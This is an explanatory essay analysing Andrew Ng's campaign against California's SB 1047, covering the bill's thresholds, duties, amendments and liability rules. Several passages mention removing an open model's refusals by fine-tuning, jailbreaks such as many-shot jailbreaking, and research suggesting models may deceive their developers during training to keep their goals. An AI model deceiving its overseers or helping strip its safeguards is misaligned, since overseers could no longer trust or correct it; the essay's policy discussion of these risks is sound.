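# Andrew Ng's case against California's AI safety bill SB 1047

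## The bill and Ng's campaign against it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on companies that train the largest and most expensive AI models. Developers would have had to test whether a model could help cause a disaster, write and follow a safety plan, and hold the model back if the risk was unreasonable. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February. Both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

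Andrew Ng, one of the bill's best-known opponents, is a machine-learning researcher and adjunct professor at Stanford University who co-founded and led Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. He also founded DeepLearning.AI, which runs online courses in the field, and invests in start-ups as managing general partner of AI Fund. He made most of his case against the bill in letters in *The Batch*, DeepLearning.AI's weekly newsletter for engineers, executives and enthusiasts. Legislators kept rewriting the bill during his campaign, so some of his objections apply to one draft but not the next.

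### Which models the final text covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the enrolled version sent to the governor, would have placed duties on developers of "covered models". A model was covered if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. A model was also covered if a developer made it by fine-tuning an existing covered model, which means training it further on additional data, using at least 3×10^25 operations that cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the operation thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds were set in the statute and could change only with inflation. Since computing tends to get cheaper, the dollar thresholds would probably have excluded more models over time.

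Meta used about 3.8×10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024 whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. That was 38 percent of the bill's threshold, so the bill would not have covered the model, whatever its training cost. Users' fine-tuned versions would not have been covered either, because the fine-tuning clause applied only to models that were already covered. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told TIME in June 2024 that no existing system would qualify, and a committee analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". A start-up building on the open models of 2024 would therefore have had nothing to file. Ng worried about whether anyone would still release the next generation of open models.

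The bill also applied to "covered model derivatives". A derivative was an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy combined with other software, a copy changed by some means other than fine-tuning, or a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The last item is oddly drafted. Taken literally, it meant that a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a covered model nor a derivative, although the bill elsewhere required developers to test for the risks of later modification in general.

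Everything turned on "critical harm", which the California Legislature defined as one of four things that a covered model or derivative causes or "materially enables":

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
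- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a serious enough crime if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The definition left out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a covered model. If a model repeated the contents of a chemistry textbook, any harm a reader did with them would not have counted. The definition also left out harm from a model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to what the software could do. The fourth item on the list has no such clear limits, which gives some support to Ng's complaint that the bill was vague.

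### What a developer would have had to do

Under the bill, a developer had to set up cybersecurity protections, build the ability to shut the model down, and adopt a written "safety and security protocol" before training began. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, including harm that might follow after someone modified the model, and be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer then had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state Attorney General on request.

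Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer also had to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take "reasonable care" to put safeguards in place. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

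Each year after that, the developer had to review its protocol and safeguards, hire an independent auditor (from 2026), publish a redacted audit report, and send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. Separate provisions protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and set out plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

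No agency had to approve a model in advance. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig cited this when they called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). The developer wrote its own plan and judged its own tests, and the Attorney General could sue if it fell short. This light structure also created much of the uncertainty, since a developer would learn for certain what counted as reasonable only if a case reached court.

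### How the bill changed

LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists ten sets of amendments, five in the Senate from March to May and five in the Assembly from June to August. Three stages matter for Ng's argument.

| | May 2024 | June to July 2024 | Late August 2024 (enrolled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained from scratch | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same |
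| Fine-tuned models | No cost floor | Compute threshold, no cost floor | At least 3×10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
| Key term | "Hazardous capability" | "Critical harm" | "Critical harm" |
| Standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| False certification | Perjury | Perjury | No perjury penalty |
| Oversight body | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency, with a Board of Frontier Models |
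| Ng's interventions | Stanford talk, 30 May; letter, 5 June | Letter, 10 July; Y Combinator talk, 25 July | TIME article, 29 August |

The spring draft had no cost floor. It also covered models that matched the performance of a 10^26-operation model with less compute, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*. That clause would have applied to more and more developers as training became more efficient. The $100 million floor prevented this. By July, the bill also referred to critical harm, an event in the world, rather than the May text's hazardous capability, which a model might possess.

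The August changes were larger. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz credits the AI company Anthropic with many of them. Legislators replaced "reasonable assurance", which had come close to requiring a promise about results, with "reasonable care", a standard for how the developer behaved. They also dropped the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator that Ng had singled out. Dropping the division was a smaller concession than it sounds, because the enrolled text gave the existing Government Operations Agency the power to update compute thresholds and write audit rules, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. One of the nine seats was for a member of the open-source community.

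### What Ng wrote and said, and when

Ng's core argument predates the bill. On 15 November 2023, three months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, he published the letter *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), about the European Union's AI Act. He praised that law's rules for particular uses, such as software that sorts job applications, but objected to its reporting duties for companies that build the underlying models. He also wrote that some companies were exaggerating AI's risks to avoid competing with open-source software. He made the same charge against large companies in a written statement to a US Senate forum on AI. So Ng already believed that laws should regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying models, and that large companies gained when laws regulated the models. SB 1047 looked to him like another example of this.

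After speaking at the US Capitol, Ng wrote in the newsletter's 8 May 2024 issue, *OpenAI Licenses News Archives, Generative Coding From Plan to Pull Request*, that he was encouraged by progress in fending off regulation, though opponents of open source were now citing national security. On 30 May he told a Stanford audience that government should regulate AI application by application, according to the Daily Journal's *Tension between regulators, AI industry on display at Stanford event* (2024).

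Ng's first letter devoted to the California bill, *Blenders Versus Bombs*, appeared on 5 June 2024. It compares an AI model to an electric motor, which can be used in a blender or a guided bomb, and singles out the bill's "hazardous capability" designation. Ng argued that this provision could make developers liable when someone else used a model to cause, say, $500 million in damage. He was writing about the text the Senate had passed in May. The Assembly amended the bill on the day the letter appeared, and twice more by 3 July.

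The next letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, is undated, but it opened issue 257 of a weekly newsletter. Counting back from issue 269, published on 2 October, gives a date of 10 July. In this letter Ng turned from general principles to the bill's specific provisions. He had read the latest draft and found it "ambiguous and very hard to follow". He objected that developers would have to certify, under penalty of perjury, an analysis of harms that leading researchers could not agree on. He also warned that a Frontier Model Division with a five-person board could charge developers fees and move the threshold for fine-tuned models, until even small teams had to pay for auditors.

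By the end of August, the bill no longer included the perjury provision or the fees, and a new $10 million minimum kept small teams outside the fine-tuning clause, whatever compute threshold the agency set. Other parts survived almost word for word. The enrolled text still required the signed statement to assess "the nature and magnitude of critical harms", and it still required developers to guard against "unsafe post-training modifications". When Ng quoted this second duty, he put an ellipsis after "derivatives", where the enrolled text has "controlled by the developer". Those words matter because they exempt copies that other people have downloaded.

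On 12 July Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, praised the "excellent argument" in Ng's July letter on X and added that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI" (Fortune, 2024). On 25 July (*Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, 2024), the start-up accelerator Y Combinator hosted Wiener and federal officials in San Francisco, and Ng was a surprise speaker. He said that if he made electric motors and were asked to guarantee that nobody would misuse them, "I would stop making electric motors." According to *Will California's Proposed AI Models Act Stifle Innovation?*, a San Francisco Chronicle report carried by GovTech, Wiener told critics at the same event that he did not mean to shut down open source and was still open to amendments, including some that Anthropic had proposed that week.

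Ng's article for TIME, *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), came out on 29 August, the day after the Assembly vote. Most of the final text was available to him by then, and he acknowledged that removing criminal perjury and adding dollar thresholds had made the bill "less bad". He still wanted a veto because the bill's principle had not changed, he thought its requirements remained confusing, and he expected the cost of compliance to discourage open releases. But he understated the effect of the thresholds when he wrote that developers below them were exempt from "some of the bill's requirements". Under the enrolled bill's definitions, someone who trained only models below the thresholds was not a "developer" and had none of the testing, protocol or audit duties.

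On 2 October, three days after the veto, he opened the newsletter with "We won!" In the letter, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, he repeated the argument about technology and applications and thanked his allies by name.

### Who else took sides

Those allies included LeCun, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Clément Delangue of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Y Combinator's chief executive Garry Tan, and the investors Martin Casado and Marc Andreessen. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Six days later, Mozilla (2024), Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI sent a more measured letter of concern. OpenAI also opposed the bill, arguing that AI rules should be federal. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action campaigned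 for the bill and jointly issued *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Besides the four professors, supporters included Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose letter, according to *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, read as if the union's real concern was AI copying its members' voices. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and said in late August that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Ng himself sat on the board of Amazon, which held a minority share in Anthropic, as his newsletter reported in *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions, Amazon's Agent Builders, Claude's UI Advance*.

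## Regulating a technology or regulating its applications

Ng's main objection to SB 1047, which applied to every draft, was that it regulated a technology instead of its applications. *Blenders Versus Bombs* defines a technology as a tool that people can apply in many ways to solve various problems, and an application as a specific implementation of a technology, designed to meet particular customers' needs. Ng had already made this distinction in *Keep Open Source Free!*, where he credited it to LeCun as well as himself. His example of a technology there was a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which other products are built. His examples of applications were a chat website and a medical device that used such a model.

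Ng's standard example is the electric motor, which becomes an application when someone puts it in a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If a law made motor manufacturers liable whenever anyone used a motor to do harm, Ng expected that they would shut down or make motors too small for most purposes. That might reduce the number of guided bombs, but it would also eliminate dialysis machines. Regulators can, however, work out what might go wrong with a particular application, such as a blender, and legislatures can ban a whole class of applications, such as certain munitions. In TIME, he added that manufacturers cannot guarantee that nobody will use their computers to hack into a bank or their pencils to write something illegal. Jeremy Howard's *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* made the same case against an early draft of the bill, using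 word processors, calculators and web browsers as examples.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The benefit or harm of a general-purpose technology almost always arises in a particular application.
2. The maker of the technology cannot control what other people do with it.
3. Beneficial uses far outnumber harmful ones, so a burden on the technology falls mostly on beneficial uses.
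4. The law should therefore govern applications and leave the technology alone.

Ng's first premise was stronger in June, when he wrote that safety "is a property of applications, not a property of technologies". In August he wrote only that it depends "much more" on the application. The August version is easier to defend but supports his conclusion less well, because if safety depends partly on the technology, some regulation of the technology might be worth having.

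### What Narayanan and Kapoor concluded

In the June version, Ng cited *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their best example is the phishing email. It looks like any other email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Similarly, most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about synthetic biology, and a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

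This is a strong argument against expecting developers to train misuse out of their models, but a weaker one against regulating models, and Narayanan and Kapoor did not use it for that. They were writing mainly about misuse and thought their reasoning applied less strongly to accidents and other failures. They made an exception for material that is harmful regardless of who asks for it, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They still saw a use for red teaming, which means testing a model by attacking it. They wanted third parties to lead it and to treat it as early warning of what attackers could do, because a developer has an incentive not to look for dangerous capabilities it may be unable to remove.

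They were even further from Ng on responsibility. They proposed that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also thought developers had a moral duty to bear some of the social cost of harmful uses, though they knew of no legal tool to enforce this. Ng adopted their claim about where safety lies, but his conclusion about the limits of regulation was his own.

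Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting around it, and that blanket statements either way do not help. Like Ng's blender inspector, safety engineers have traditionally assessed a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads at particular speeds, according to *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025). Frontier AI researchers, however, usually study questions that do not depend on one application, such as whether a model can evade human control.

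### The rules Ng wanted, and Wiener's answer

Ng favoured regulating applications. In TIME he welcomed the Defiance Act, a bill against non-consensual deepfake pornography that the US Senate had passed unanimously in July 2024, and the Federal Trade Commission's action against fake product reviews. He also asked California and the federal government to fund research into harms that nobody had yet identified, and then to target the harmful applications. He argued that open models would help because academics can study them, spot problems and propose fixes.

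Wiener answered that California was already regulating applications. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he told Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren that the legislature had begun the session with more than 50 AI bills and still had about 30 in progress on 11 August. One bill extended the crime of "revenge porn" to deepfakes, another required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content, and a third required impact assessments for automated decision tools. He wrote that the legislature normally addressed problems one bill at a time, so nobody should expect SB 1047 to cover them all. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, likewise recommends rules for both frontier systems and particular uses.

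Wiener's list shows that California did not have to choose between regulating the technology and regulating its applications, but it doesn't answer Ng's claim that regulating the technology does damage regardless of what other laws exist. One bill on the list, the watermarking bill SB 942, is also hard to classify. It required providers of generative AI systems to offer tools for detecting content made with them. The harm it addressed was deception, which happens in use, but the duty fell on the provider before any user had decided what to make, so by Ng's definitions it looks like a rule on technology.

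Application rules are not always lighter, either. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, examine HB 1709, a Texas bill under serious consideration until March 2025. It required risk plans and impact assessments from companies whose AI systems made decisions affecting people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. It defined "decision" so broadly that advertising a job on social media might have required an assessment, since an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Such a law creates paperwork for a great many businesses, while Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier of AI development. Ng could fairly reply that his own examples were much narrower, such as a law against fake reviews, which puts no burden on an honest shop.

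### How the law treats parts and ingredients

Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, compared SB 1047 with the rules for drugs, aircraft, food, cars, electrical appliances and houses. Most of these comparisons support Ng's case for regulating the blender rather than the motor, because they concern finished products with a known purpose.

Parts and ingredients are a better test of this distinction, and governments regulate some of those too. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft engine designs separately from the aircraft. American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the federal government, which also screens the people who handle them. A 2019 European Union regulation restricts sales to the public of some chemicals that can be made into explosives and requires sellers to report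 suspicious purchases.

The aircraft engine is the least useful of these comparisons, because its purpose is known and the worry is that it will fail. The chemicals are much closer to Ng's case. Hydrogen peroxide bleaches hair and disinfects surfaces, and almost everyone who buys it has an innocent reason. Europe still restricts strong solutions of it, because waiting to regulate a harmful use would mean waiting until someone had made a bomb. So there is no general legal principle that dual-use inputs should go unregulated.

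Ng's best reply is that such lists are short and each item is there for a known reason. No government licenses chemistry as a whole. SB 1047 selected models by computing power and cost, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research had found models above 10^26 operations especially likely to be capable of catastrophe. The threshold was a rough way to cover the next generation of models. This reply is partly persuasive, but the threshold determined only which developers had to test their models, not which models they could release.

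The chemicals example also shows a weakness in the premise that good uses outnumber bad ones. Counting uses ignores how much good or harm each one does, and one engineered pandemic could outweigh a very large number of helpful chats. Ng's evidence for the premise was also thin. In TIME, his statement that beneficial uses vastly outnumber problematic ones linked to a Reuters report that Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, which is a claim about the bill rather than about how AI is used. He made a better case in a June 2026 letter in The Batch, using the example of commercial hair braiding. Braiding carries a small risk of infection, and many US states require hundreds of hours of training for a licence. Ng would rather have no regulation than that much. He argues that regulation can do more harm than it prevents. This is true of braiding, but whether it is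 true of frontier AI depends on how bad the worst harms could be.

### Whether the maker has any control

Ng had good evidence that no developer can guarantee its model won't be misused. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* he pointed out that anyone with an open model's weights can fine-tune away the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and that nobody knew how to prevent this. Closed models were vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals. He cited work by Anthropic's Cem Anil and colleagues on "many-shot" jailbreaking, an attack that worked on leading models.

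But a motor manufacturer can't see how its motors are used after it sells them, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can see the requests and close an account. The motor analogy therefore suits open-weight models, which developers can't control after release, much better than hosted ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think that spotting malicious use afterwards is far easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account. Bengio drew the opposite lesson from developers' loss of control over open models. He cited one that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography, against its terms of use, and wrote that after the release "we can never go back". If developers can act only before release, that is an argument for applying the law then too.

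### People who already intend a crime

A rule on applications works well on people with something to lose. A hospital will comply with a rule on medical AI because it wants to stay open. Someone planning a biological attack is already breaking laws that carry the heaviest penalties, and one more law about the use of AI is unlikely to deter them. For deliberate attacks of the kind the bill covered, the two main options left are to make the means harder to get or to make the attack less likely to succeed.

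The second option is Ng's best answer. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences belong where attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of malicious links stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Ng argued in The Batch that better tools for finding bugs will eventually favour defenders, who can patch the bugs. But software is the easy case, because a patch can reach millions of machines quickly. Wiener quoted the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected that AI models would soon be able to create new pathogens and said that "today we cannot defend against those things".

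The motor analogy also doesn't account well for expertise. A bomb-maker who cannot get one motor can buy another, and no motor teaches anyone to build a bomb, but a sufficiently capable model might give its user knowledge they could not otherwise have had. SB 1047 was written for this case, which is why its definition of critical harm excluded harms caused by publicly available information.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in 2024 that a would-be bioterrorist could find the information online, and that the hard parts were getting materials, keeping cultures alive and spreading the result. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do. With colleagues, they had found that the marginal risk of open models was low for finding software vulnerabilities and substantial for non-consensual intimate imagery. Wiener quoted an expert tester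 of one model who thought such tools had become "quite good" within a year at helping with biological weapons. This is a disagreement about facts, and the answer can differ for each model and each kind of harm, so analogies to pencils and motors cannot settle it.

Ng's position on cybersecurity later shifted. In his June 2026 letter in The Batch, he described Anthropic's Mythos model as a significant step forward in finding vulnerabilities automatically, and acknowledged "a legitimate risk" that attackers might exploit bugs before defenders could fix them. He also supported a White House order under which laboratories could voluntarily share frontier models with the government, though he considered it "a close call". He still opposed unreasonable liability for misuse, and a voluntary scheme is very different from SB 1047. But the risk he acknowledged came from what a model could do for almost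 any capable attacker, before anyone had built it into a particular product.

### When a model acts on its own

Ng's definition of an application assumes a customer with a need, but some of the risks that most worry the bill's supporters involve no such customer. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a model that learns during training to deceive its developers. Experiments had produced preliminary evidence that models might do this to avoid losing their original goals, although researchers disputed how far the results would apply to ordinary use. A later user could hardly detect such a tendency and might be the one deceived, so rules on how customers use AI would do little to prevent the harm.

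Ng could reply that a model does nothing until somebody runs it, connects it to tools and gives it permissions, and that this setup is the application. This reply works for an airline's booking agent, because the airline chose what the agent could access. It works less well when the developer is training a model or using it internally. If "application" covered everything a developer does with its own model, regulating applications would include regulating development, which Ng wanted to avoid.

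### One model sold as two products

Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), is a useful test of all this. It introduced two products that are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. For version 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) called the pair "two configurations" of one model.

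This supports Ng's claim about safety. The same trained model is suitable for the public in one configuration and only for vetted organisations in another, so an inspector who looked at the model alone could not tell how dangerous it was to offer. The safeguards also have the weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted for systems that cannot determine a user's purpose. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut an earlier version's biology blocks by about 85 percent because they were stopping too many harmless requests, though virology and toxicology stayed off limits.

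His conclusion about the law holds up much less well. Neither product is an application in his sense, since customers can use both for many purposes. Anthropic added the safeguards and decided who could have which version before any customer built anything, because of what the underlying model could do. A regulator limited to applications such as blenders and dialysis machines would have no say in those decisions. The arrangement also depends on Anthropic keeping the weights, since anyone who had them could try to fine-tune the safeguards away. Even without the weights, a Fable user with a good enough jailbreak would have something close to Mythos.

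Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that a US government directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the directive came three days after Fable 5's launch and followed a disagreement over a possible jailbreak. The restriction applied to all users, whatever they were using the models for. On balance, the case favours the bill's defenders, because the important safety decisions were the developer's. It also suggests that a law should cover how a developer configures and releases a model, as well as how it trains one.

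### Regulating the company

A third possibility is to regulate the company that develops the model, rather than the model or its uses. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House science office, suggested this in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), arguing that companies change more slowly than models. He and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan then developed the idea in their paper on entity-based regulation. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI.

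They had two main complaints about SB 1047's approach. The first was that training compute was becoming a poor guide to a model's ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which was trained to reason before answering and did better when it used more computing power to answer a question. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold. The second complaint was that some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own a capable agent that lacks information about weapons and a weaker model that has it, and the risk would come from using them together.

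Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise the bank itself because its products can become risky overnight if it is badly run. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules for AI developers should be, from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. A company might report at regular intervals on any dangerous new capability it had found, which would avoid arguments about when a modified model counts as a new one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also treats the developer as one possible basis for a threshold, along with a model's cost, capabilities and impact.

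This approach would deal with some of Ng's worries. Start-ups and university groups would be exempt however much computing power they used, as long as their spending stayed low, and nobody would have to decide whether a motor is safe. It would not satisfy his principle, because it would still regulate how companies develop a general-purpose technology. It would also probably cover large companies that release open models, such as Meta. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that if dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper models, many of the developers would be too small for the law to cover, and they have no very good answer to that.

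## Liability for misuse by others, and what it would have meant for open models

In Ng's motor analogy, the manufacturer is liable for any harm anyone does with a motor, however careful the manufacturer was, which lawyers call strict liability. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (20 May 2024), Wiener wrote that he had rejected others' proposals for automatic liability for damage. SB 1047 required "reasonable assurance" in its earlier drafts and "reasonable care" in the enrolled text. Both standards were more lenient than the rule Ng described.

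### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

Under the June text, a developer's safety protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a covered model or derivative with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that, under the bill, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", although critics often described the requirement as a duty to prove that every possible use was safe. The assurance still had to cover both the original model and copies that other people had altered.

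Reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct, so a careful developer could meet the standard even if its model later turned out to be dangerous. Brookings expected the change to bring less rigour in safety but more legal certainty, because courts have hundreds of years of precedents on reasonable care. The enrolled text listed four factors for a court to consider:

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
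- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risks.

These were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer that did well on all four could still lose.

One clause did not fit the new standard, because it prohibited release if there was "an unreasonable risk" of critical harm, without mentioning care. Under a literal reading, a developer that tested diligently but missed such a risk would have violated it. A court might have read the clause more leniently, since negligence law also depends on which risks are unreasonable, but the clause gives some support to Ng's fear of liability for honest mistakes.

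### When the state could sue, and for how much

Only the Attorney General could sue under these provisions. Under the enrolled text, the Attorney General could seek an injunction over any violation. Civil penalties required a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings describes the August amendments as allowing a suit only once critical harm had happened or was imminent, but the enrolled text also allowed earlier suits for an injunction. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, so an early suit would have been difficult but possible.

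The bill capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the market price of the computing power used to train the model, and for a later violation at 30 percent. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those caps were $10 million and $30 million. But the Attorney General could also seek damages, punitive damages and legal costs, which the bill did not cap. After a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage, the penalty would have been a small part of what the developer could owe.

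The enrolled text would also have voided any contract term that shifted this liability to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. A company releasing an open model therefore could not have used its licence to shift the liability to downloaders.

### Whether developers were already liable

Wiener's main reply was that developers already had to take reasonable care. He wrote in his May letter that under existing negligence law, anyone harmed by a model of any size could sue its developer. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), sent on 1 July, he called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law", because only the Attorney General could sue and only over the largest models.

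This is a good answer to anyone who thought developers had no liability before SB 1047. An injured person can sue a negligent motor manufacturer too. But the bill would have added to existing law. The enrolled text expressly preserved every other duty and remedy, so a developer would have faced lawsuits from the Attorney General as well as private ones.

Wiener also acknowledged that this area of law was "new and unsettled". Before holding a developer responsible for a stranger's crime, a court would ordinarily have to decide whether the developer owed the victims a duty and whether the crime broke the chain of causation. SB 1047 would have settled part of this in advance by prohibiting the release of models with an unreasonable risk of "materially enabling" a catastrophe. So some of the liability was probably new, but it was unclear how much.

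Mowshowitz thought the bill mainly added transparency, by requiring developers to publish their safety plans and undergo audits. A court could then use the plan as evidence if something went wrong. He expected that a developer whose negligence led to a catastrophe would already lose heavily under existing law. If he was right, much of Ng's complaint was about ordinary negligence law, which the veto left in place.

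### Ng's objections in July

Ng's most alarming claim in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* was that developers could go to jail because compliance certificates were signed under penalty of perjury. Wiener had already addressed this concern in his reply to Y Combinator, explaining that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so a wrong prediction made in good faith does not count. Ng seems to have understood this, since he suggested that developers could rely on expert advice to show they did not intend to lie. Brookings adds that prosecutors rarely charge perjury, though some people worried that an ambitious prosecutor might. Legislators removed the perjury penalty in August, leaving false statements to be handled under existing law on documents submitted to public agencies.

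Ng's complaint about vagueness was stronger. Wiener replied to Y Combinator that critics should suggest better wording, which was a fair invitation but did not make the existing wording clear. The August amendments helped a little. The June text required the signing officer to specify "the nature and magnitude of critical harms" that a model might reasonably cause, whereas the enrolled text required "an assessment" of them, which an officer could honestly sign even if it later proved wrong.

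Ng's other example of vagueness was the duty to protect models from misuse and unsafe modification. The ellipsis in his quotation was misleading because it removed the words "controlled by the developer". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, reproduces the proposed text with those words. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists later versions dated 20 June and 3 July, then none until 19 August. The words were almost certainly in the draft Ng was reading in July, since they were in both the June text and the enrolled text.

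Ng also began his quotation just after the word "cybersecurity". The full clause was about protecting a model from theft and tampering while the developer still controlled it, which companies with valuable software already do. Other clauses would have supported his case better because they did apply to copies outside the developer's control, including the duty to take measures against unreasonable risks from derivatives.

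He also worried that a prosecutor might persuade a jury, years later, that a developer's precautions had been unreasonable. He wrote of a "conviction", but reasonableness was a civil question under the bill. Negligence depends on what was reasonable at the time, and the August factors let a developer rely on its protocol and test records. Hindsight would still have been a problem, because the third factor did not specify whether a court should compare a protocol with others from the year of release or with better, later ones. The June text had required the proposed Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions, which might have helped. Calvin's list of the three most important functions that survived the division's abolition does not include this one.

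Ng's objection to an unelected board was partly right in July. In June the Assembly committee had called the Frontier Model Division's discretion over the thresholds "considerably constrained", because new thresholds had to reflect scientific literature and accepted standards, and the division could not change the $100 million minimum. But fine-tuning had no such minimum until the August amendments set one at $10 million. The enrolled text addressed Ng's fear of capture by barring board members from having a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The amendments increased the state's power in one respect, because the Government Operations Agency's rules for auditors would have been binding, while the division would only have issued guidance.

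The same $10 million minimum addressed most of Ng's concern about small teams. Even in July they were not at immediate risk, because reaching the fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25 operations would have cost roughly $30 million at that month's computing prices. Ng worried that prices would fall or that regulators would lower the threshold, and either change could have brought small teams under the bill until legislators set a minimum in dollars. Wiener's assurance that start-ups were exempt was therefore more reliable in August than when he gave it.

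### When a stranger modifies an open model

Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing to train a covered model and publishes its weights. A stranger downloads a copy, fine-tunes it to remove its refusals, and gets precise instructions for a power grid attack that does $600 million of damage. Brookings reports that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

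A stranger who used an open model in an attack would be liable for it, but probably couldn't pay for the damage. On the usual reading of SB 1047, which Mowshowitz gives, the company that trained the model would also remain responsible for any copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million. Someone who spent more than that and passed the compute threshold would become a developer and take over responsibility for the new version.

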